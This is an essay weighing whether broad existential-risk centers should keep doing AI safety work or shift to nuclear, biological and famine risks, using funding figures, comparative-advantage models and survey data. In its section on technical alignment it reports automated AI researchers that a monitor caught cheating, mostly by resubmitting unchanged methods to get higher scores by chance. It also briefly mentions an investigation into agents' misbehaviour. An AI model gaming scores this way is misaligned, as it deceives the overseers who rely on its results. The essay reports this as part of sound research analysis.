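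Coefficient Giving says that AI safety is short of people rather than money. The nuclear field lacks money, so a center that already has funding for a post would help meet that need by using it for nuclear work. If the center instead had a good researcher but no money for a salary, it would find AI funders far easier to persuade than nuclear funders.

The nuclear donors who left had reasons, however. An evaluation MacArthur commissioned of its program found that grantees had helped reduce nuclear risk and had kept important lines of communication open. But it found no visible path from those results to the foundation's main goals, which included an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The decline in funding began long before MacArthur left. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in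 1984 to 25 ten years later. Some funders thought arms control had stalled. Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president at MacArthur, said many analysts doubted that private support had done much to end the Cold War.

This counts against assuming that a dollar achieves much in nuclear work. It is weaker evidence about the projects an existential-risk center would choose, because MacArthur was trying to eliminate stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, and a program can fail to do that but still make a war between great powers less likely. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, one of the consortium's funders, suspect that donors focused on immediate need and measurable results and gave too little thought to the scale of the danger. If they are right, the field has little funding for what 80,000 Hours would call a bad reason, and the shortage does suggest good opportunities.

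Another possible bad reason is a shortage of grantmakers' time. Arepo, a commenter on Todd's post, asked why Open Philanthropy didn't do more, since it could double the field's funding with little effect on its own budget. Todd, who ranked AI safety and the worst biological risks higher, was not convinced that this was a mistake. He added that small grants in an unfamiliar field take staff hours that could go into much larger grants elsewhere, and he thought the field might suit medium-sized donors who want to specialize. Arepo replied that if nobody else was stepping in, Open Philanthropy could hire more staff. If Todd is right, the largest funder's absence is weak evidence that nuclear projects are bad, since some may be too small to be worth its attention but still large for a center.

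### Recovery after a collapse

More fundamentally, Arepo complained that effective altruists "systematically" underestimate nuclear risk by concentrating on wars that kill everyone. A war that leaves survivors could also destroy humanity's long-term prospects if the survivors had to rebuild without the easily reached fuel and minerals that the first industrial societies used up. They might then spend much longer at a dangerous level of technology and be less likely to get past it safely.

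Ord replied in the same thread that he had allowed for this. For nuclear war and supervolcanoes, his working assumption was that a collapse of civilization is about ten times as likely as immediate extinction, and that humanity would recover from 90 percent of collapses. Collapse without recovery is then about as likely as immediate extinction, so including it doubles the total risk. His total for nuclear war in *The Precipice* was 1 in 1,000 over a century, compared with 1 in 10 for AI.

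The table varies his assumption to show how much the dispute matters. It keeps the rest of Ord's figures and treats the two problems as equally tractable. The third column compares only philanthropy, where AI safety's expected total for 2026 is about forty times the nuclear total. The last column adds the American civilian budget to the nuclear side and the British institute's budget to the AI side.

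| Chance of recovery from collapse | Existential risk from nuclear war | Value of the next AI dollar ÷ next nuclear dollar, philanthropy only | The same, with government money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.55 in 1,000 | 4.5 | 213 |
| 90% (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 117 |
| 60% | 2.5 in 1,000 | 1 | 47 |
| 50% | 3 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 39 |
| 0% | 5.5 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 21 |

If only philanthropic spending counts, AI's lead on Ord's numbers is just 2.5 to 1, which a good nuclear hire could easily outweigh. Someone who puts the chance of recovery below 60 percent should then prioritize work on nuclear war over AI, even if they accept everything else Ord believes. But if the government's $2.3 billion funds the same kind of work as the charities do, AI stays far ahead even if no civilization ever recovers. Whether to count the government's money therefore matters more than the argument about recovery,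 though it gets much less attention. AI's actual lead is probably between the figures in the two columns, since part of the civilian budget is for work that philanthropists also support.

Ord thinks rebuilding civilization would be easier and faster than building it the first time. Arepo doubts this, partly because inherited blueprints would take survivors only as far as the society that had just collapsed, and many of its designs depend on materials such as cheap plastic. A new civilization might also collapse, leaving even less phosphate rock and fuel for the next one. Repeated collapse is the most worrying of these possibilities, but it requires humanity to fail several times. Neither Ord nor Arepo offered evidence that would settle the disagreement.

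Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be too low or too high. He says it leaves out how living on the brink of war makes other existential risks worse. He also gave the size of the arsenals as one reason for not going higher, and in 2024 he expected them to grow, perhaps by a lot. But he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with the arsenals of that time to cause human extinction. Vasco Grilo, also replying in the thread, puts the yearly chance of extinction through nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, which he calculates to be 843,000 times lower than Ord's. He adds that extinction by war would probably not be permanent for intelligent life, since another intelligent species would have a billion years to evolve. He bases his estimate of how long that would take on the 66 million years since the last mass extinction, which is a single case. Anyone who accepts even a small part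 of Grilo's reduction can leave nuclear extinction out of the comparison, regardless of how much funding goes to preventing it.

### A view from public health

The people in that thread had mostly read the same books, but the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health took a different approach. Its 35 experts measured threats in years of healthy life lost and treated anything that could cause the loss of more than a billion such years by 2100 as a major catastrophe. They identified seventeen threats, including obesity, smoking, air pollution and cuts in international aid. When they presented the findings in Berlin in October 2026, they singled out two, nuclear conflict "with nuclear famine" and malicious use of AI, as carrying a risk of extinction within 75 years (quoted in NDTV's *AI, Nuclear War, Bioweapons May Trigger End Of Humanity By 2100*).

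This is the outside support that premise 4 needs for nuclear war. According to Common Dreams, the Commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, and warned that famine would reach every region, even those far from the fighting. It therefore attributed the extinction risk partly to famine, the least-funded part of the problem. An accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* called the likelihood of both dangers low. "Low" could mean Ord's 1 in 1,000 or a much smaller probability, so the Commission's list supports taking nuclear war seriously but doesn't rank it against AI.

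The Commission's other category, "malicious use" of AI, includes bioweapons that people design with AI's help and even the loss of control over AI systems that pursue their own goals. The Commission lists natural pandemics and climate change among the fifteen threats without extinction potential, and it doesn't list volcanoes at all. Under this classification, a center that switched from AI to engineered pandemics would still be working on AI. It would get furthest from the crowded field by switching to nuclear war and the famine that would follow, but even there the new grants lean toward AI. When Carnegie launched the consortium, half of the example subjects it named were about AI and the other half were about outer space.

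## What a small center adds when labs, governments and large funders are active

A center's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with its work and what would have happened without it. If a lab would have finished the same project a month later, the center's impact is close to zero, however dangerous AI is. According to Premise 3, most of a small center's AI work is now work that others would soon have done anyway. That is true if the center's work and other groups' work are substitutes, so that additional work elsewhere makes the center's redundant. But they may be complements, in which case the center's work becomes more valuable as other groups do more.

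Whether a center duplicates or complements other groups' work can reverse the argument from crowding. Let c be the center's effort, o everyone else's, and k a positive constant. If both do the same work, its value is k × ln(c + o), and the next unit of the center's effort is worth k/(c + o). Since c is tiny compared with o, tenfold growth in o cuts that to about a tenth. If the two kinds of work are useful only in combination, with a value of k × √(c × o), the next unit of the center's effort is worth (k/2) × √(o/c), and tenfold growth in o about triples that. Most real projects fall between these extremes, so it makes sense to assess each kind of AI work separately.

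### Technical alignment research

Technical alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. A center that does it now competes with AI systems as well as with labs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated researchers that they had built from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on one failure at a time. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the score on several benchmarks, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times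 as large.

For comparison, 28 people each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had published a paper on one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours costs less than $1,000, excluding processors. The people earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 each.

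Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had no chance to test an idea and improve it. The comparison is also uneven because the automated score is the best of roughly 150 methods, while the human score is the best of about four. Even if the scores of both sides' methods followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one.

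In the deception chart in Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while six human researchers closed 20 percent on average. According to the text, though, the best automated method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. If both figures use the same measure, one of the six researchers must have closed about 60 to 70 percent of the gap, with only one day and one attempt.

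Another result is more worrying for a center that hopes to contribute ideas. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. However, the agents could do without a new human idea partly because they all had a survey of the published literature to draw on. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique.

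A center should therefore probably leave raising a model's score on an existing benchmark to others. Labs can also do this work on models that outsiders never see. In 60 hours, a weaker Anthropic model closed 65 percent of the gap for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Someone still has to decide what to measure, because the agents have nothing to optimize if a failure is new or rare and nobody has built a benchmark for it. Methods they developed against a single benchmark did not generalize. So a good test for an overlooked failure becomes more valuable as automated search gets cheaper. Someone also has to check the agents' work. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but the monitor and the agents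 were both Claude. Anthropic has published the code, so a center could rerun the experiment with a different monitor.

The labs also think there is more work to do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, wrote that they had far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. This suggests that a newcomer could do more than repeat others' work. But the shortage was also their reason for automating research, and if automation succeeds, the shortage will end first for questions whose answers can be clearly scored. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. A center with a strong theorist could still do useful work on those open-ended questions.

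### Model evaluation

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face is the best recent example of what a small outside group can add. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and they used AI tools for much of the reading.

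The outsiders were useful because OpenAI gave them access but did not employ them. The original plan was for two days. When they noted in their second report to the company that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set. An outsider without access could not have found the gap, and an employee might have had more trouble publicizing it.

Their independence had limits, though. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than a hundred. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope. METR took no payment, but the three used about $400,000 of free computing credits, more than the combined annual pay of three academics earning $100,000 each. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies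 from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. One reader blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as American transport accident investigators.

So an evaluator that takes no money from a lab can still depend on it for access. A center without access can criticize the terms of access freely because it has no such relationship to protect, but it has much less evidence to work with. Deeper investigations would increase that disadvantage. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused such misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would work, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

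AI labs are giving access to a few specialists. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. None of the three is a broad-mandate center. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz calls them credible partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

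A center that runs general tests on public models is therefore a weak substitute for groups that know more. SecureBio is a more encouraging example because it specializes in biosecurity. Labs need people who understand pathogens to judge whether a model's advice about them is dangerous. A center's knowledge of another risk may thus be its best way into AI evaluation.

### Policy advice

Now that the British government has its own experts on AI risk, a general briefing on why advanced AI might be dangerous adds little to what they already know. But governments now also have decisions to make and money to spend, which can make specific advice more useful than it was in 2012.

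CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says nobody has settled who should pay outside evaluators, how much access they will get or whom they will report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". The subject became more urgent in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information.

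A small center could study how auditors, drug regulators and accident investigators dealt with the problems that AI evaluation now faces, without needing access to a model. Labs and evaluators both have a stake in the rules for evaluation, so neither is well placed to give neutral advice on them. The center's work would also complement spending on evaluation, because good rules become more valuable as that spending grows.

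Policy work may lack advocacy more than research, however. The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects in AI, and he cites an estimate that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of his report, work to get safety measures adopted receives less than a tenth of the funding that research does, though this rests on "quick estimates". Dickens also thinks that the labs' policy work mostly opposes safety regulation. If so, the labs' entry into policy does not make a center's advice redundant, although it may make officials less likely to follow it.

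Drafting legal clauses and meeting legislators is awkward work for a university center because it takes a lot of time and produces few papers, and an academic who campaigns for a bill may stop looking neutral. A center could hire one person with legislative experience to turn its research into text legislators can use. Such text is still rare enough that it would matter much more than another report on general principles for governing AI.

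### Long-range strategy

Strategy research is the study of which dangers deserve attention, in what order, and what a good outcome would look like. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford was known for it. A history of the field compiled in 2026 appears to show that other work has since displaced it. The history lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as publications, grants and the founding of organizations. The category "foundations and strategy", which includes broad thinking about global risks, forecasting and mathematical theories of agents, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026.

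On this evidence, strategy work did not shrink, and its share fell from 67 percent to 6 percent because everything else grew faster. The early period contains only nine events, six of them on strategy, which is less than one a year over nine years. Leaving out grants, the last period contains 82 events, about five of them on strategy, which is two a year over two and a half years.

Even this is uncertain, because the compiler searched the last few years far more thoroughly than the early ones and warns that the counts reflect how much was recorded, not how much happened. The counts also give a five-person research group the same weight as an international summit. The history does support the claim that strategy is now a small part of a large field. But in the logarithmic formula, the value of the next dollar depends on how much work already exists, which a falling share doesn't show.

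A better argument for strategy research is that its value grows with funding. Suppose research persuades donors to change their grants so that their AI giving becomes 1 percent more effective. In 2022, when donors gave perhaps $200 million a year, that would have been worth as much as an extra $2 million. With $1.5 billion expected in 2026, it would be worth $15 million. The research costs about the same in both years, so the newcomers have made a good strategist more valuable.

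A center's research for donors is useful only if it changes their grants, however large the field is. Large funders employ their own researchers, who know which grants are available and may reach the same conclusion sooner. A center is most likely to change a decision when it can show that a funder's framework has missed something, such as how an AI incident might affect a nuclear crisis.

### Training people

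Large donors can pay for new jobs, but somebody has to prepare people to fill them. Leaders in the field who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small February meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, broadly agreed in written memos that AI safety was short of talent rather than money. In 2024 Todd had suggested that the field was mainly short of mentors and managers, since many junior people had recently joined. Several people also told him that it lacked people who could "practically get stuff done".

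New money seems to make centers' experienced researchers more valuable as supervisors for students, but it also pays for other training programs. Suppose a center trains ten people, and in 2022 four of them would not have entered the field without it. If other programs would now take three of those four, the center adds one person to the field instead of four. That person would have to contribute four times as much as each entrant did before to make up the difference. A center could roughly estimate how many people it adds by finding out what happened to the good applicants it turned down.

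One Summit attendee thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programs for the labs, and preferred programs for experienced people who could start organizations and bring others with them. When AI agents cost $4 an hour, training people mainly to raise scores on known benchmarks is a poor investment. Students will probably be harder to replace if they learn to notice failures that nobody measures, or to explain a test result to a minister.

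### Neglected questions within AI

Many effective altruists favor a middle position, in which centers keep working on AI but move to questions that others ignore. The idea predates the recent growth. Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021) asks whether someone who misses the small, friendly field of earlier years should leave, put up with the change, or start a small sub-field within it. The field probably had no more than several hundred people at the time, so how crowded a field feels is evidently a bad guide to marginal value.

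Todd's 2024 list of gaps is still the usual starting point. It includes the misuse of AI, the concentration of power, and whether digital minds could be sentient. The last was the most popular of the newer topics, but he did not think it was clearly the most pressing. He was more interested in new organizations that would use AI to improve forecasting and decisions. He also mentioned measures that would help if very powerful AI arrived within three years, though he suspected that most people could do little in that case.

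Dickens agrees that digital sentience and AI-enabled coups are important, but sees "no visible path" to solving them before AI transforms society. His four favorite projects are instead to talk to policymakers about existential risk, write legislation on it, make language models more considerate of animals, and develop plans for animal welfare after very powerful AI arrives. Rethink Priorities describes his report as reviewing 34 areas and identifying 77 organizations, but Dickens says he really reviewed only two areas, advocacy and animals, in three months and without a background in policy. His list identifies some promising gaps in those two areas, but it can't be used to rank them against the rest of AI safety.

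The Summit also surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers, which give a wider range of opinion. The median respondent gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The organizers also asked whether, on the current margin, the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

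- AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support, with a mean of +0.78. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it.
- "Better futures", meaning work to improve the future that humanity gets if it survives, had a mean of +0.51.
- Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger at the center of most technical research, had a mean of −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on it, and those who expected it later leaned clearly toward less.

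Another question let people choose up to three of fourteen sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15 percent of the 58 people who answered. The average sub-field would have received 21 percent if everyone had used all three choices, so technical research was somewhat below average.

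These answers fit the middle position very well, but that may partly reflect who was invited. A commenter objected that the organizers had chosen people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by the most prominent people who held those ideas, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. Several of those memos treated human takeover as a priority. The commenter guessed that the attendees represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another critic listed five schools of thought, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of them were decently represented.

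An organizer agreed that the event had selected for people concerned about existential risk, and that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover. But the organizer added that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, that many people had already thought about these questions, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos, though the data on this last point were incomplete. This makes it less likely that the reading list produced the result, but it does not address the complaint about who was invited.

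The score for misaligned AI may also reflect an assumption by some people that the total was fixed, so more work on human takeover had to mean less work on something else. The score is small in any case, since eight more people answering "less" than "more" would produce it. One respondent said that all the problems deserved far more support and that the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. The survey therefore shows which questions this group considers neglected, but gives little independent evidence that working on them would achieve more.

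Gaps of this kind may have room for few people, as Todd said that most of the problems that would remain after alignment could not yet absorb many. This limit is a serious problem for a donor with a billion dollars but hardly matters to a center filling one post, unless many centers choose topics from the same lists. One more researcher on AI-enabled coups might be very useful, but the tenth to arrive in a year would have trouble finding a supervisor.

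Gaps can also fill quickly. The same history of the field recorded 24 new organizations in 2024, many of them specialist groups of one to five people. It found no separate grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million in funding by mid-2026, although most of that sum is the budgets of government institutes that also do other work.

If five people work on a question and their number doubles every year, then by the logarithmic formula a researcher who starts now and stays for five years will produce about 39 percent of what they would have produced had the number stayed at five. That is about as much as they would produce on a question that stayed at 13 people. If AI safety as a whole stayed at 1,100 people, the question would still be the better choice as long as its k was more than about 1/85 of the whole field's. Rapid growth is therefore a reason to start early and avoid ten-year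 programs, but only a weak reason to ignore neglected questions.

A question may also be neglected because the obvious solutions are bad. Replying to Todd, Chris Leong bet that most attempts to prevent the concentration of power would do more harm than good by spreading dangerous technologies that nobody can defend against. This objection applies to proposals that would give more people access to powerful models. It applies less to research on how constitutions or armed forces could resist an AI-enabled coup, because that research would not have to spread any technology.

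### Independence and the donors

A second opinion is useful only if the reviewers are free to disagree. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Donations from its employees are a harder case. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the company's February 2026 safety policy, has noted that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company.

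Transformer quotes a forum commenter who expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The lack of a grant does not prove that motive, since a funder might also turn down a protest group because it doubts that protests work. But outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart, and a center that wants to criticize a lab may hold back rather than risk losing funding. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

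The centers are also part of this network, since Coefficient Giving and Tallinn have both funded some of their work. No evidence here shows that either donor has influenced what a center published. The risk is that centers avoid certain projects without being asked, which would leave no record.

In 2024 Todd thought $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy could be worth several times as much as the same sum in Open Philanthropy. Robi Rahman objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very inefficiently or diversifying poorly. Todd replied that funders with different views make better decisions over time, and that if the community has $20 billion to give away, decisions 10 percent better are worth $2 billion. He added that talented people do not like their careers to depend on so few decision-makers. Another commenter, Jason, pointed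 out that some of a new foundation's money would go to things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway.

Todd's reasoning also supports having some researchers whose salaries do not come from the main AI donors. A university can pay them, but it can also freeze a center's hiring, as Oxford did. A broad mandate also offers some protection, because a center that gets its nuclear funding from a foundation and its biology funding from a government can survive losing an AI donor. A center that works only on AI could lose most of its budget by criticizing a lab that its donors had reason to protect.

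## Comparative advantage and what the centers have chosen

Premise 5 is that a broad-mandate center can do good work on nuclear war, pandemics or famine. Even if that is true, it may be a poor reason to move away from AI, because the same people might do even better work on AI.

Economists would ask where the center's comparative advantage lies. A center has a comparative advantage in biosecurity if it gives up less AI work for each unit of biosecurity work than another group would. Absolute advantage means producing more in the same time. Even a group that is better than its neighbor at everything can't have a comparative advantage in everything. Neglectedness describes the problem rather than the people who might work on it. Hardly anyone studies how to feed the world after a huge volcanic eruption, but a center full of AI theorists may have nothing useful to add.

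### An example with two groups

Suppose a small center and a specialist AI institute can each spend a year on AI or on biosecurity. All the figures are invented.

| | AI work in a year | Biosecurity work in a year | Biosecurity work given up per unit of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small center | 2 units | 4 units | 2 units |
| AI institute | 10 units | 5 units | 0.5 units |

The institute has the absolute advantage in both subjects, but the center has the comparative advantage in biosecurity because it gives up half a unit of AI work for each unit of biosecurity work, while the institute gives up two. If both groups split their time evenly, they produce 6 units of AI work and 4.5 of biosecurity work. If the center does only biosecurity and the institute spends a tenth of its time on biosecurity and the rest on AI, they still produce 4.5 units of biosecurity work, but their AI work rises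 to 9 units.

Whether the center should move also depends on the relative value of the two kinds of work. A year of its AI work is worth more than a year of its biosecurity work if one unit of AI work is worth more than two units of biosecurity work. If a unit of AI work is worth three, both the center and the institute should work on AI, despite the center's comparative advantage in biosecurity. The two groups should specialize in different subjects only when a unit of AI work is worth between half a unit and two units of biosecurity work.

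The center's rule does not use the institute's figures, but they matter if the two groups can coordinate or if the center tries to guess which work will get done without it.

The earlier comparison of AI with biological risk illustrates the rule. Under its assumptions of $1 billion a year for biology and a weight of 10 on AI, the next dollar is worth 10/R times as much in AI as in biology, where R is annual AI spending in billions of dollars. If a unit of work costs about the same on average in both fields, the same ratio applies to units of work. It falls to 2 when AI spending reaches $5 billion a year, and above that level the center should move to biology. Without its comparative advantage, the center should move only above $10 billion.

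At the 2026 level of about $2 billion, the ratio is 5 to 1. A year of the center's AI work is worth 10 and a year of its biosecurity work 4, so the center should stay in AI. With the weight of 3 that Ord's estimates imply, it should have moved to biosecurity at $1.5 billion. The center's skill doubles the value of its biosecurity work in this example, but the disagreement about weights is much larger than a factor of two.

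The 2 and the 4 are the weakest numbers. Nobody measures a research center's output in units of risk reduced, and a director who has spent ten years hiring AI researchers will naturally be inclined to think the center is good at AI.

### What a change of subject costs

The example also assumes that the center can change subjects immediately. Suppose instead that the center has to retrain its AI staff, who produce no biosecurity work in the first year, 2 units in the second and 4 in each later year. The answer then depends on how far ahead the center can plan.

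| Planning period | Biosecurity work if it moves | AI work if it stays | Moves when a unit of AI work is worth less than | AI spending at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 4 a year | 2 a year | 2 units of biosecurity work | $5 billion |
| 10 years | 34 | 20 | 1.7 units | $5.9 billion |
| 5 years | 14 | 10 | 1.4 units | $7.1 billion |
| 3 years | 6 | 6 | 1 unit | $10 billion |

Over a three-year grant, the delay cancels out the whole advantage of moving. A center that relies on short grants will therefore tend to continue its current work, even if moving would be better in the long run.

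The delay mostly disappears when a post falls vacant, because the center can hire somebody who already knows the new subject. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had many vacancies by design. It gave people contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it offered about 30 percent of them an extension. It used short contracts so that it could take chances on unusual researchers in a university that almost never dismisses anyone, but they also made it easy to drop a topic.

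Hiring in a new subject was harder. According to Sandberg, senior appointments were "nearly impossible to arrange" for people whose home discipline was not philosophy, because the institute belonged to the philosophy faculty. The institute did build a biosafety team, but a center in that position can't simply appoint a senior virologist. Money doesn't remove the obstacle. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, and much of it stayed unspent because the faculty could not or would not process the hiring.

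Students' interests also limit a center's freedom to teach only AI or to drop it. Holz told Physics Today that his students in Chicago want to be broadly informed and dislike being told to pick a single threat. Some of them also want to learn about AI in particular. Jo Jiao, who studies mathematics and philosophy there, helped start an undergraduate AI safety group with its own speakers, research groups and fellowship.

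Some donors pay only for AI work. Suppose this means the director can raise money for two AI researchers or one biosecurity researcher. The choice is now between 4 units of AI work and 4 units of biosecurity work, and the center should move to biosecurity only if a unit of AI work is worth less than a unit of biosecurity work. How much the two AI posts add also depends on what the donor would otherwise have done. They add nothing if the money would have gone to an equally good AI group, but a great deal if the donor has run out of good people to fund.

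Nuclear grants are different because most of the promising proposals in the nuclear consortium's first round got nothing, so a center that wins such a grant takes it from another applicant who could have used it well. Unrestricted money is therefore especially valuable in the poorer fields. A few projects may avoid the problem by paying for themselves. At Stanford, Luby is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms, and he told Physics Today that it could make the food supply more resilient if it becomes efficient and profitable. Investors could then fund its expansion even if they had never considered nuclear winter.

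### Cambridge and Chicago

The Cambridge center (CSER) has kept its range of subjects, and by January 2025 its website also listed systemic risk and global justice. In 2025 it opened a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, medicine and politics. The center plans to take its first doctoral students in fall 2027.

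S. M. Amadae, the center's director, defended studying a range of risks in an interview with Physics Today. A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, she said, so a measure that makes society more resilient can help against several risks. She thinks considering several threats together "enables a broader-minded analysis" than taking them one at a time.

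Her point about shared remedies changes the numbers in the example. If each unit of biosecurity work also does a quarter as much good against some other risk, the center's 4 units count as 5. The center should then move when a unit of AI work is worth less than 2.5 units of biosecurity work, which happens at $4 billion of AI spending instead of $5 billion. This adjustment is useful but modest, and a similar one would apply to some AI work.

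The Cambridge center may have a comparative advantage in projects that combine climate, biology and AI. It already employs people who study all three, so such a project costs it less than it would cost an AI institute, which would have to hire climate and biology researchers. That is a good reason for the center to take on joint projects, but a weaker reason for it to write an ordinary climate paper that a climate department could have written. Specialists also sometimes find connections between risks on their own. ALLFED, for example, studies only food, but its work covers both nuclear and volcanic winters.

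Some of the center's other work also suits a place with many kinds of expertise. Its researchers have spent time inside government agencies, advising on arms control and online regulation. They have joined role-playing exercises with military leaders, and Amadae was struck by how easily the officers could be persuaded to buy more types of weapons. One researcher developed something a frontier lab is unlikely to produce, an index that helps large investors see what their bonds pay for so that they can avoid fossil fuels or AI.

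The degree follows the same logic. CSER says it aims to train researchers and to place "well-informed partners" in policy and industry. The University of Cambridge wants graduates to be able to weigh proposals for reducing global risk by their feasibility, their drawbacks and their fit with existing institutions. A finance ministry official choosing between flood defenses, vaccine factories and AI testing might find that training more useful than a course on one of the three. The first graduates were moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they make better decisions there. The degree also commits the center to covering a broad range of risks, because the center has to keep staff who can teach all of them.

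Amadae explains why the center studies many risks, but she does not say in Physics Today how it divides its posts between AI and the others, or whether the growth of AI safety has changed that division. The center does accept funding for AI work. One of its researchers, Alexandru Marcoci, won an Open Philanthropy grant in April 2024 for work on testing AI agents, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The center's breadth fits the comparative-advantage argument, but nobody there has publicly used that argument to decide how much AI work is enough.

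Holz's reason for breadth in Chicago is that the danger from AI generally comes from AI combined with something else, which is closer to a claim about comparative advantage. To work on AI in nuclear command systems, for example, an AI institute has to learn about early warning and launch procedures, and an arms control group has to learn what language models get wrong. A center that already has experts in both fields gives up less to do the work than either of them.

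But Holz's argument covers only part of AI risk. It is strongest for misuse and accidents, where AI makes an older danger worse. Training a model not to deceive its users does not require expertise in missiles. And if an AI system took control by being better than people at nearly everything, the "something else" could be almost any part of society, so knowing about one part would not help much.

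His students work on a broader range of topics than his remark suggests. Their summer projects have included some that don't need AI, such as how to deter an Iran capable of making nuclear weapons, the climate after a nuclear war, and how to detect pandemics through wastewater. More than 100 students have taken part since 2022. The laboratory gets some of its funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and evidently has not had to work only on AI in return.

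### A program that dropped the other risks

The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, by contrast, limited its program to AI safety and governance in its 2024 announcement. ERA once stood for Existential Risk Alliance, and each summer the fellowship had brought students and young researchers to the city to work on biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war, AI or questions that cut across them. In a footnote to the announcement, ERA said it wanted to direct its resources toward "an increasingly capable emerging technology" and referred people with other interests to Chicago's summer program.

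Moritz, who had managed ERA's research on AI governance, pointed out underneath that AI had been increasingly capable in 2023 too, and asked what had changed. ERA attributed the decision largely to "our comparative advantage" and its track record. It said Cambridge had exceptional AI talent and ERA had close ties to two AI research groups at the university. Four of the six former fellows whose stories it had published were working on AI safety. Young researchers could also make a difference more easily in AI organizations than in settled fields such as nuclear policy or climate.

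Most of this concerns absolute advantage. Cambridge may be an excellent place for AI research, but so are London and San Francisco, and ERA would also have needed to ask what Cambridge could do for the other risks that those cities could not. A former manager of ERA's climate research raised this objection, arguing that Cambridge's distinctive strength was collaboration across risks, largely thanks to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, while London probably had more people in AI governance. Moritz noted that the AI groups had been in Cambridge for years and that the same reasoning could justify a broad program, given the broad center nearby.

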